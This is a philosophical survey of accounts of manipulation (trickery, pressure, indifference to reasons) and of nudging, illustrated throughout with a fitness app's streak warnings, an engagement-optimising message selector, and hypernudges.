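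The drawback of this account is that it implies sincere people can't manipulate. A racist who stirs up fears that he thinks are justified isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is a child who sulks because she believes that her wishes matter more than other people's. The philosopher Gillian Brock offered Noggle the counterexample of a sincere advertiser. Noggle accepted the consequence and compared the advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat and is wrong but not lying. He stresses that one can still condemn the racist for being a racist.

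Others, including Jason Hanna, prefer the correct standards. On their view the racist does manipulate his listeners, because the fear he arouses really is unjustified. But then a person who repeats a false rumour in good faith may be a manipulator too, which seems harsh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

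Much of the dispute disappears if we separate what the influencer did from what happened to the target. Suppose a zealous designer believes that missing a day's walk is a serious moral failing, and writes messages to match. He isn't conniving, because that depends on his own standards, but his sincerity has no bearing on whether a user has come to feel much guiltier than she should. Noggle recognises this distinction and deliberately starts with what it is to act manipulatively. For questions about the user's autonomy, the effect on her matters at least as much.

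When the message comes from a company, it may also be unclear whose beliefs to consider. The person who wrote the streak warning might think that loyalty to a team is a good reason to walk, while the manager who approved it might think the guilt is silly but good for business.

Barnhill's own definition, from 2014, also requires that the person fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, not in her self-interest. Barnhill's wording applies this condition to the way the person falls short, not to what she goes on to do. For the woman with 6,200 steps, that means the excessive guilt, which usually isn't good for anybody, even though a walk is usually good for her. So a company can't escape the definition just by showing that its users got fitter.

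### Pressure without a trick

Trickery theories still do not easily explain many cases of manipulation. A child who nags his parents for an ice cream need not trick them. Emotional blackmail can also be honest. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, and he means it, she is right to believe that refusing will lose her a friend, and her distress is appropriate.

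In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about consent to medical treatment, described manipulation of this kind as pressure. Their example is a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is the best course, but he feels intimidated and thinks agreeing will improve his relationship with the doctor, so he takes it. This isn't coercion, because he could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be awkward and hard. The case lies between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts a great deal.

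The pressure account easily covers nagging, emotional blackmail and peer pressure. It doesn't cover Iago, who plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room to deceive Othello but puts no pressure on him. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this, and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

The pressure account alone is also too broad. A library that charges a small fine for late books puts pressure on its readers, but nobody calls the fine manipulative. A friend who truthfully says she will be disappointed if you miss her concert also puts pressure on you. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver offered a narrower version in 1992, in which the influencer has given up trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead applies calculated pressure to what seem to be the manipulable parts of his motivation. This version excludes the friend, but it relies on the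 word "manipulable", which is close to the word they were trying to explain.

One could combine the two accounts by defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow defended roughly this view in 1978, though he counted pressure only if it played on a supposed weakness. But it would be odd for one word to cover two such different things by accident, and this definition does not explain what they have in common. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is part deception and part coercion. Many real cases mix the two, as when somebody exaggerates how much a teenager's friends will despise her for not smoking. However, other cases seem to involve only peer pressure or only misdirection.

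### Is giving in a mistake?

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, whether it uses trickery or pressure, works by introducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. In pressure, it is akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement, as when someone lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't.

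In the ice cream example, the father thinks his son should not have one, and he still thinks so after ten minutes of nagging, even counting the unpleasantness of ten more. He buys it anyway to get peace now. The nagging made the worse option harder to resist, much as temptation does, and Noggle had already classed temptation as manipulation in 1996. The theory also explains why the library fine is not manipulative, since a reader who returns a book to save money has made no mistake.

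The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts the claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia (acting against one's better judgement). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that claim will convince people.

The doctor example itself gives good reason for doubt. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have judged correctly, since he might need that doctor for years and the drug might be harmless. Tonya may also have judged correctly if Irving is her oldest friend and his demand is small. Both do what seems best to them under pressure, yet Irving, at least, still looks like a manipulator.

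Noggle could reply that these people have made no mistake and so are victims of something else, perhaps a mild threat or a hard bargain. That reply is consistent, but he would have to give up some of the cases that made the pressure account attractive. The classification would also depend on subtle facts about the father's judgement. His son has merely negotiated if the father decides that quiet is worth an ice cream, but has manipulated him if the father decides that it isn't and buys one anyway. The two cases would look identical to an observer, and the father himself might not know which one he was in.

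Cohen also questions whether mistakes are bad in a way that explains what is wrong with manipulation. People often experience manipulation as a violation, but few feel violated by a mistake. The obvious reply is that it matters who caused the mistake, just as being pushed is different from tripping over a kerb. But then the wrong seems to lie in causing the mistake, and the theory's defenders need to say more about that.

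### Using a person's ability to reason

Massimo Renzo's claim that manipulators use their targets' ability to respond to reasons is part of a fuller account from 2025. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

Othello, for example, draws conclusions from evidence, as any sensible person would, and Iago counts on this. Renzo describes the victim's agency as "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself."

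Kind manipulation also fits this description. An app that secretly uses a woman's wish to be healthy to get her out of the house may serve her own goal, but Renzo would say that the people behind it have still imposed an end on her, that of achieving this goal. They have not treated her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

The difficulty is that "reasons" is ambiguous. Suppose the woman has a small stress fracture in her foot and doesn't know it. The fracture gives her a strong reason to stay in, but going by what she knows, she has none. A message that gets her walking interferes with her response to the first kind of reason but not the second. Renzo's requirement of intention helps, since nobody at the company knows about the fracture either, but the account is hard to test until it specifies which reasons count.

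### The streak warning, one change at a time

The warning reads, "Your streak ends at midnight. You're about to let your team down." Whether it is innocent depends on a few facts it leaves out.

**The team really will lose.** Suppose the woman joined a team of five in a charity challenge. Everyone must reach 10,000 steps every day for a month, and if anyone fails, the sponsor keeps its money. On day 26, the message is true and highly relevant, and it would be strange to feel nothing. If the designers agree, they have not tried to lead her astray, so on the trickery account this isn't manipulation. She makes no mistake by going out, and the message helps her respond to a reason she has. Only the bare pressure account counts against the message, because it makes staying in harder. That seems to be a fault in the account, since a teammate could send the same message without anyone calling him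 a manipulator.

The mistake account gives a different answer if she has a sore knee and has decided that she ought to rest, even if it means losing the donation. If the message wears her down until she goes out against that judgement, she has acted akratically, and the pressure has worked in the way Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works. One truthful reminder hardly seems enough to do this, but six between 8 pm and midnight might be.

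The company may also have made the rule that one person's bad day counts against the whole team because it knew that people would walk for their friends when they wouldn't walk for themselves. If so, it truthfully reported a consequence that it had created. Rudinow's best-known example has the same form. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed, and the admitting officer turns him down. He then climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the officer now has little choice but to admit him. Smith deceived the police about his state of mind, but he got his way with the officer by changing the situation.

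Renzo draws a similar contrast in earlier work on war. Soldiers who put civilians in front of them give the enemy a genuine new reason not to fire, whereas people who brainwash a child soldier alter the child's values. The team rule is like the first case, though far less serious. In 1996 Noggle preferred to call such tactics "maneuvering", and compared the difference between maneuvering and manipulation to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Whatever the tactic is called, a user who objects to the charity rule should direct her complaint at the rule, and her complaint is much weaker if somebody explained the rule to her before she joined.

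Now suppose that the warning is false, because the challenge counts the team's total and the other four have already walked enough for everybody. The company knows this and sends the warning anyway. This is a lie, and it is wrong on the trickery, mistake and Renzo accounts. Renzo's account explains particularly well why it is objectionable. The company is relying on the woman's sound reasoning. She cares about her teammates, believes that they need her, and acts accordingly.

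If the falsehood comes from a fault in the software, which hasn't yet received the other members' counts, the dispute over standards arises again. Nobody tried to mislead her, so by the influencer's standards nobody acted manipulatively, but she has put on her shoes because of a false belief. She could reasonably be annoyed about the fault without feeling used. She could reasonably feel used if the company learned of the fault and left it alone because it was raising step counts.

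**The guilt is out of proportion.** In the last version, the team will lose only a cartoon badge that nobody much cares about. "You're about to let your team down" is then technically true, and a defender of the message could say that it contains no lie. But people normally use the phrase when others have relied on someone and will suffer for it. If the writers chose it because it makes users feel that kind of guilt about a badge, they are doing what Hansel did when he got Gretel to give too much weight to something she already knew. On the trickery account this is manipulation, provided that the writers themselves don't think a badge merits the guilt. On Renzo's account it is manipulation even if a walk is just what the user needs, since she goes out for a bad reason.

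Proportion is hard to judge, partly because people don't start from the ideal setting. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) criticise many philosophical accounts for overlooking how far actual people fall short of ideal rationality. If the woman habitually shrugs off promises to her friends, a strongly worded message might bring her closer to the concern she ought to feel. But the company would need grounds for thinking this about her, and it sends everyone the same message.

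Whether the streak warning is manipulative therefore depends mostly on what the team stands to lose at midnight, which the message doesn't mention. A warning that said "If you miss today, your team loses its badge" would let her decide how much to care. If the company found that this version hardly worked, that would be fairly good evidence that the original worked through inflated guilt. The words about the team and the words about the streak should be judged separately. Her own streak is a number on a screen, and whether she should care about it is a question about her aims more than about trickery.

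### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think that no single element is common to all manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

Cohen (2025) remarks in *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his book on manipulation, that manipulation is everywhere in our lives but poorly understood. He goes on to treat it as a cluster concept, meaning that cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. It fits an influence better the more the influence has features such as an intention to work on the person in that way, getting into her head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency,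 effects she does not want, and departure from what people would expect in the situation.

The badge version of the streak warning scores high on some of these and low on others. It affects her thinking and exploits a vulnerability, but it isn't very hidden, since anyone who has used such apps will expect it. On Cohen's view it is somewhat manipulative, and there need not be a further fact about whether it is "really" manipulation. This matches how people talk about such messages better than a yes or no does. But it is less helpful to a designer deciding whether to send one, especially since Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. For example, he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

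Others do without an exact definition for practical reasons. Barnhill recommends finding the feature of an influence that prompts the accusation of manipulation, and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for his proposed legal right against manipulation.

The definition matters least on Sophie Gibert's 2023 view that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some separate right. This view explains what is wrong with the false version of the streak warning, if users have a right that companies not lie to them. It is harder to apply to the badge, because the company more or less told the truth and took nothing from her. One could propose a right not to have others inflate one's guilt, but without independent reason to believe in that right, this only restates the complaint the theory was supposed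 to explain.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, thinks the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. He also points out that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, which are unusual settings. Poker players accept that the others will bluff, so a bluff that wrongs nobody at the table doesn't show that misleading people is generally innocent.

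The same excuse would cover the woman's teammates but not the company. She chose to play, so she could hardly complain if a teammate teased her for being 3,800 steps short. The company might make the same argument, since streaks, teams and badges all come from games, but it is not one of the players. It wrote the rules and can see everyone's score, and she probably did not think of it as an opponent when she signed up.

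## Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Theories that define manipulation as hidden influence, trickery or pressure don't clearly settle whether the optimiser's message is manipulative, because nobody deliberately hid how it works or meant to mislead the woman or wear her down. Michael Klenk's account can still be used to classify the message, because it depends on why the influencer chose a method, not on how the method works.

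### What the account requires

Klenk holds that someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The requirement of an aim rules out accidental influence. If a neighbour's new running shoes happen to make the woman want a walk, the neighbour hasn't manipulated her. The other requirement concerns the method, not whether the person influenced has a reason to do what the influencer wants. A car salesman who rightly believes that a buyer needs a new car still manipulates her if he talks about her colleagues' envy only because such talk helps sell cars.

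Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk disagrees, because people often have good reasons for quick, unreflective reactions. Someone who shouts "Car!" at a pedestrian gives him an excellent reason to jump, even though the shout is not an argument and he has no time to deliberate.

Klenk applies the test to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. Would its designers have sent them even if they had shown users no reason to meditate? If so, perhaps because notifications raise engagement, they are manipulative. (His own sentence about Headspace has the answers the wrong way round, but his definition makes the intended test clear.)

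The account covers both open and hidden influence. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion against a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of his aim. He does this because it is likely to work, so on this account he is manipulating her. Klenk thinks Janice's father is also manipulating her, but this is less certain, because he believes she ought to feel guilty and may see himself as pointing out a reason.

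The mood-timed prompt is manipulative on this account if the company picked the hour only because the woman was likely to comply. Telling her about the timing would not alone change that. The company would need a different reason for the timing, for example that walks help with low moods and that she would want to be reminded of this when she is in one.

### From recklessness to indifference

Klenk (2023) acknowledges in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that other philosophers had already defended similar ideas. Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that people can manipulate without intending to lead anyone astray. They need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get that person to do it, and they may not even realise they have this aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this argument with Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents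 to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends that.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and ignoring it. Klenk's 2023 wording does not require this knowledge. An influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method, so someone can manipulate without ever having thought about reasons.

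Gorin proposed that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, though it need not bypass or damage anybody's rationality. In one of his examples, a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, but she doesn't care about the environment herself, and would presumably have used insults if they had been more effective. Klenk uses this example against the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. The politician isn't trying to give anybody a faulty belief or an excessive emotion, so the trickery account has difficulty explaining what is manipulative about her.

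In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk separates manipulative acts from manipulated people, much as Noggle does, and his definition covers only the acts. The politician can therefore be manipulative even if her voters are not manipulated. They believe true things on good grounds, so they may have little to complain about.

Klenk also compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude "carelessness". Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and skilled manipulators plan with great care.

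### How the optimiser arrives at its message

Suppose the software starts with forty messages written by a copywriter. At 8 pm it sends each one to a thousand random users and counts how many open the app within an hour. It drops the worst thirty, generates variations on the best ten, and repeats the process every night for a month. The winning message is "Someone on your team is catching up with you", and the software sends it to the woman with 6,200 steps.

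The message has an aim, since the software keeps it for its effect on users. But no step in the procedure depends on whether a message gives the user a reason. The software assigns messages at random, counts only how often people open the app, and drops messages according to that count. The copywriter may have cared about reasons, but the software judged useful drafts and merely unsettling ones by the same count. Because the procedure selects messages for their effect and disregards reasons, the message is manipulative.

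Less obviously, the wording makes no difference to whether the message is manipulative. On the narrow reading that Klenk adopts, only the influencer's grounds for choosing a method matter. Suppose the winning message had been "It's dry until nine, then rain all night." This gives her a good reason to walk now, but an influence that reveals reasons only by luck is still manipulative. A sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative, even if it fails.

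Optimising for steps instead of app use would be a better goal, but the software would still count as manipulative because it would keep whatever messages got people moving, whether or not they gave people a reason to move. Klenk explicitly allows for manipulation that benefits its target. Banning false messages would not be enough either, because a message such as "You won't believe tonight's leaderboard" may be true and still give nobody a reason to do anything.

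The verdict would change if editors first removed every message that didn't tell users something true and relevant to whether they should walk. The software could then pick the most effective of the rest. Klenk tentatively suggests that the wish to reveal reasons need not be the only or main motive, as long as it helps to cause the choice and would do so in a range of other circumstances. The editors' filter must therefore hold even when it conflicts with the company's interests. If the company lets a rejected message through because it would raise app use by a tenth, it was never seriously trying to show users their reasons for or against walking.

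The company could instead ask users each morning whether last night's message had helped them decide, and use the answers to select messages. The company would then no longer be indifferent, because its designers chose the measure to find messages that help. The method might not work very well, though, because people may rate a flattering message as helpful and, like the magician's volunteers, may be wrong about what influenced them.

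In 2021 Klenk argued that machines faced an obstacle in principle to influencing people without manipulating them, since most machines could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That argument is out of date, because a language model can now judge whether a message mentions a relevant reason well enough to do much of the editors' work. A company that leaves out this check therefore can't use technical limits as an excuse.

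### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Klenk originally defined manipulation in terms of aiming and disregarding, which sound like mental acts. The optimiser has no intentions of the ordinary kind. There are five main answers to whether it can still manipulate, and the choice between them also matters for the law.

**Intention is necessary, so software cannot manipulate.** This answer reserves the word "manipulation" for those we can blame, but it leaves out influence that nobody intended. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people things that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing all sorts of users videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, and even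 users who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer intended none of this, so on this answer nobody has manipulated the users. A strict requirement of intention is also hard to reconcile with the fact that small children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions.

**No intention is needed.** Pepp and her colleagues hold that an influence manipulates people if it bypasses their reasoning and is present partly because it tends to do so. Without the second condition, the view would be far too broad. In the post's example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, since the stranger doesn't look that way because of the effect on Daniel. The algorithm, however, shows the videos because they keep people watching. Pepp and her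 colleagues conclude that algorithms really can manipulate people.

**Software manipulates only in a looser sense.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to an earlier chapter by Pepp and her colleagues, and mentions Sven Nyholm's similar idea of "manipulation-like" influence. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk say the chapter explores more than one option, including talking as if machines manipulated us even if they don't literally do so. The 2024 post takes a firmer position. The looser sense avoids an argument about the minds of machines, but we still need to know whether manipulation-like influence is objectionable for the same reasons as actual manipulation.

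**Indifference to reasons is enough for manipulation.** In 2024 Klenk replaced intention with function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and this explains the design even if no individual intended it. Likewise, the optimiser's message is there because it raised app use. In Klenk's later wording, the test is only whether an aim of revealing reasons helps to explain why the message went out. This attributes no attitude to the software, which answers the possible objection that all software is indifferent and so meets the condition too easily.

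**The fault is the designer's lack of care.** On this view, the algorithm is manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways. The view has the advantage of identifying someone to hold responsible, though responsibility may be hard to divide. In the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement resembles collective action and cannot be traced to any individual's intentions. The view also implies that there was no manipulation if a company took every reasonable precaution and its software still settled on a message that exploited people's worries. Klenk's chapter on injustice suggests why this is unsatisfactory. If Iago had been a machine, Othello would have had the same complaint about how he came to believe that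 Desdemona was unfaithful.

The forecast of rain shows where Klenk disagrees with Pepp and her colleagues. Klenk has to call it manipulative because of how the software selected it. Pepp and her colleagues can say it isn't, because it works by giving the woman a reason. Their verdict is closer to common sense, since she has little to complain about if the forecast is useful. But Klenk's test is much easier to apply. An auditor can read the selection procedure, whereas finding out whether a message bypasses people's reasoning takes research that nobody at the company has done.

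Both views are partly right about the optimiser's message. The procedure is manipulative because it selects messages without regard to reasons, and the company is responsible for running it. Whether the message manipulated this woman depends on how it influenced her. "Someone on your team is catching up with you" probably did manipulate her, if she opened the app out of unease about a race she doesn't care about, but the forecast did not. If an analyst discovers that the winning message works through unease and the company keeps sending it, the company is knowingly using that unease. Even people who think manipulation requires intention should then call it manipulation.

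### A pleasant colour

Few people would say that a designer acts manipulatively when she gives the app a soft green background because users linger on it. The indifference account implies that she does, because she is aiming at an effect and the colour reveals no reason to linger.

Some choices of colour aren't manipulative. If the designer simply likes green, she isn't trying to influence anybody. If she chose green because it makes the numbers easier to read, she is trying to help users see how they are doing. But many ordinary design choices can't be defended in either way, and neither can much of the music, lighting and packaging in shops. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions count as manipulative on this account.

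His main reply is that an action can be manipulative without being wrong. He thinks parents often manipulate small children permissibly. An action either is or isn't manipulative, but its wrongness comes in degrees, so he can say that the green background is manipulative but hardly wrong.

This is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation much weaker. A company accused of manipulating its users could answer that a café owner who uses warm lighting does the same, and critics would need a separate theory to explain why the company's conduct is worse. Klenk also allows that coercion may be manipulation with force added, so on his account "manipulation" no longer refers only to influence that falls between persuasion and coercion.

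Klenk's suggestion that revealing reasons can be one motive among several clears a designer of manipulation if they wanted the screen to be both attractive and readable, but not if they only wanted people to linger. In 2024, he still listed excessive breadth as a key challenge for his account.

One could narrow the account by applying it only to decisions for which people would want reasons. Most people would want reasons when deciding whether to go out tonight or stop scrolling, but not when deciding on the colour of a background. The green background would then matter only if it made users noticeably less likely to stop scrolling. This repair seems sensible, but whether something counts as manipulation would then depend partly on facts about the target, which Klenk's narrow reading excludes.

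The account can also be too lenient. The zealous designer writes his guilt-inducing messages to show users what he takes to be their reasons, so he isn't manipulative on this account, just as he wasn't on Noggle's. For the same reason, Breakthrough, the app that Klenk and Hancock suspected of manipulating Cordula, seems not to count as manipulative either.

### True explanations that manipulate

In 2022 Hao Wang argued that transparency about how an algorithm works, a common remedy for hidden influence, can itself be manipulative. His example, which Klenk discusses at length, is the FICO score, a credit score that over 90% of American lenders use. The kinds of data that go into it are public, so people learn, for instance, that paying bills on time raises their score. Wang thinks they gradually come to see the score's standards as natural and neutral, and stop asking whether the system is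 arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from such disciplined borrowers. Given the lenders' power, Wang regards this as exploiting a vulnerability, and therefore as manipulation.

Ulrik Franke replied that following these norms can be in the borrowers' own interest, and questioned whether conscious reflection is always valuable. Klenk argues that treating norms as objective is an ordinary human tendency, not a special weakness. He adds that if the scoring system is unfair, the problem is the system and not the truth about it. But truthful information could help to keep an unfair system going if it makes people less likely to challenge it. Klenk answers that borrowers would then only miss a benefit, not suffer a further harm. That distinction is little comfort to the borrowers. His stronger reply is that nobody has shown that transparency has this effect.

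He nevertheless agrees with Wang that transparency can manipulate, because an organisation may have the wrong reasons for choosing how it explains things. For example, an organisation might want to be open about its algorithm because it thinks openness is right, and might choose to publish a video rather than a text. It manipulates if it chooses the video to win favour with users and researchers, even if every word is true, but not if it chooses the video because people will understand it better.

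The same could happen in the step-counting app. The woman taps "Why am I seeing this?" and reads, "You've walked 6,200 steps and your goal is 10,000." Both numbers are correct, but suppose the company tested several true explanations and kept this one because the people who read it were least likely to turn off notifications. The explanation is then manipulative by Klenk's test. It also leaves out the most useful fact, that this message got more people to open the app than the others did. If she knew that, she might reasonably give the message less attention.

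Klenk goes too far when he counts as manipulative companies that publish an explanation merely to satisfy a regulator. If a company doesn't care what its users do, think or feel as a result, it has no aim of influencing them, so by his own definition it isn't manipulating them, only being unhelpful. A company that made the explanation unreadable so that users would give up and press "Accept" would have such an aim.

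## Nudges and continuous personalised nudging

Under Klenk's test, whether the pre-set goal of 10,000 steps is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. The company may have picked that number because it helps people think about their walking, or only because it keeps them opening the app, and a user can't tell which. Writers on nudging start instead with what the user can still easily do.

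A nudge is supposed to leave incentives much as they were, but the definition in Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book mentions only economic ones. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, point out that, taken literally, this definition would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge, because the shock isn't an economic incentive. They follow Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who say that a nudge must not add much time, trouble or social sanctions to the alternatives either.

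Under this correction, a company that buries its feedback app's step-goal setting three menus deep is arguably no longer nudging, because it has made the goal more trouble to change. The streak warning may not be a nudge either, if the woman gets off the sofa because she is thinking of four annoyed teammates.

### The case for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that it leaves every option open. If a cafeteria puts fruit at the front, a customer can still reach past it for chocolate cake. They add that the manager has to put something at the front, so she will influence her customers whatever she does and might as well do it thoughtfully. They think she should aim to make customers better off by their own standards. They call this policy libertarian paternalism.

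People can nudge without being libertarian paternalists. Some American Medicare patients get generic drugs by default, and Saghai (2013) notes in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* that this nudge is mainly meant to save money. An app company can likewise nudge purely for revenue.

This defence relies heavily on the claim that influence is unavoidable, which Thaler and Sunstein think makes opposition to nudging a non-starter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers inevitably bump into one another. He sees a rival for the job in the same car and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did. Hansen and Jespersen make the same point more bluntly when they say that everyone must die some day, but this doesn't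 justify killing anyone.

The analogy shows that a deliberate nudge needs a defence of its own. It doesn't show that deliberate nudging is wrong, since Jones also harmed his rival and a good nudge is supposed to help. The developers who pre-set the woman's goal had an obvious alternative, which was to ask her for a number when she installed the app. The wording of the question might have influenced her too, but she would at least have had to think about the answer.

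Hansen and Jespersen also see an inconsistency in the claim that nudges leave options open. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges because people so often fail to act on their considered preferences and eat whatever is in front of them. Yet they rely on people's ability to ignore what is in front of them to show that nudges leave people free. A customer may be free in principle to take the cake but quite unlikely to do so in practice.

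### Tests for an acceptable nudge

Saghai tries to say when an option is open in practice. On his account, an influence preserves freedom of choice if it removes no options and the person could easily not go along with it if she didn't want to. Resisting is easy when three conditions hold:

1. She is able to become aware of the push.
2. She is able to stop herself from going along with it.
3. Nothing in the influence or her circumstances makes either of these much harder. The usual culprits are time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and deference to authority.

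People can become aware of an influence without being told about it. Saghai cites psychological evidence that they tend to notice when something steers them away from what they firmly want. Like a nudge, what he calls a "behavioural prod" works through quick, shallow thinking and leaves the options open, but it is hard to resist. One of his examples is a television advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

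An influence can be both effective and easy to resist if many people don't much mind either way. A nudge towards fruit, for example, can sway customers with no strong views, while those who came for cake still take cake. We should be more suspicious of an influence that also works on people who wanted the opposite.

The mood-timed prompt looks like a prod, however gentle its wording, because its timing probably fails the third condition.

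Thaler and Sunstein offer another test, taken from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public, and they recommend the same rule to companies. Hansen and Jespersen argue that a nudge can pass this test and still be unacceptable. The company behind the mood-timed prompt might be happy to tell a conference that walking lifts low moods and that it times its reminders accordingly, but the woman receiving them would not be there to hear it.

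Hansen and Jespersen therefore look at the nudge itself and ask two questions about it. One is whether it engages reflection. They hold that every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but "type 2" nudges do so in a way that affects reflective thinking, whereas "type 1" nudges change behaviour without involving it. Alain Samson gives a pair of examples from hotels. A card saying that 80% of guests reuse their towels is type 2, and a policy of not changing towels unless the guest asks is type 1. The other question is whether the nudge is transparent, in the sense that the person could reasonably be expected to see both what it is for and how it works. The two questions produce a grid, which these examples fill in:

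| | Aim and workings are clear | Aim or workings are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflection (type 2) | A hotel card says that most guests reuse their towels | A surgeon quotes the survival rate, not the death rate |
| Does not engage reflection (type 1) | A hotel changes towels only on request, and a notice says so | A cafeteria manager brings in smaller plates so that people eat less |

Hansen and Jespersen use the word "choice" only for the results of reflection. In their terms, the surgeon manipulates a choice, the cafeteria manager manipulates behaviour, and the hotels manipulate neither.

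The political theorist Martin Wilkinson argues that manipulation depends on how an influence works and on whether the nudger is trying to control the target. If he is right, transparency can't fully solve the problem, because a nudge may pervert a decision even when the person notices it. A patient can know that "90% survive" also means 10% die and still feel better about the operation than if she had been told "10% die".

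Wilkinson also warns against sorting nudges by technique. His water bill in New Zealand states how much an average household of each size uses. Some customers probably cut back just to match the norm, so the bill arguably manipulates them. But the same information gave Wilkinson a good reason to look for a leak, because his household used more than average, and he found one and fixed it. He thinks agreement matters too: people who agree to a nudge may still be manipulated, but nobody has violated their autonomy. This is one reason to treat nudges that people set up for themselves separately.

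### The pre-set goal

The message "Your goal today is 10,000 steps" does well on these tests when judged as a push towards tonight's walk. The woman can read it and stay on the sofa without losing anything. The app doesn't send it at a moment of weakness, its purpose is obvious, and it prompts her to think about a gap of 3,800 steps.

The number is harder to judge. Saghai's test is whether she could easily resist if she did not want to go along, but she had no view about step goals until the app supplied one. He says that the test doesn't apply when an influence creates a preference where there was none, and that such influences are not nudges, though they may still be permissible. In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) changed the condition to whether the person can easily resist the attempt to influence them. The number might meet that condition, since people who have never thought about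 step goals are no worse at refusing them. The original wording still captures a real concern, which is that nobody has asked her what she wants.

The message is also slightly inaccurate, because the company chose the number described as "your goal". "We've started you at 10,000. Change it here" would be more accurate and hardly any longer.

The goal must also suit the user. Ten thousand steps may be sensible for a healthy office worker but unreasonable for someone with lung disease, so the company can't claim that the same target makes both of them better off by their own standards.

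The pre-set goal is an acceptable nudge if she can easily change it, the app shows where it came from, and it is roughly right for her. It isn't manipulative merely because it is a default. But meeting these conditions doesn't make the goal her own, and over the months she might come to judge her days by a number she never considered.

### From speed humps to Google Maps

An app that has data on each user can set a goal that suits her and change it over time. Yeung (2017) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that this kind of personalisation makes nudging far more powerful and more troubling.

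She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. A driver who doesn't mind the jolt can take the hump at speed, and one who ignores a suggested turn gets a new route. But the hump is crude, because it slows ambulances along with everyone else and stays the same until somebody removes it. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic and revises its advice as they change.

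Yeung treats regulation as a feedback loop, like a thermostat's. Engineers fix the goal of a speed hump in advance, but the software behind a hypernudge can revise both the goal and the nudge. The software adjusts what a person sees in response to her behaviour and to trends across all users, and it sends data back to the company for other uses. A change to Facebook's software can reach millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

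Her criticisms concern motive, deception and opacity. On motive, she discusses the experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether other people's emotions affected what they posted. On deception, she argues that many nudges are designed to exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning. Hypernudges worsen the usual worries about opacity because they depend on complex software that companies protect as a trade secret.

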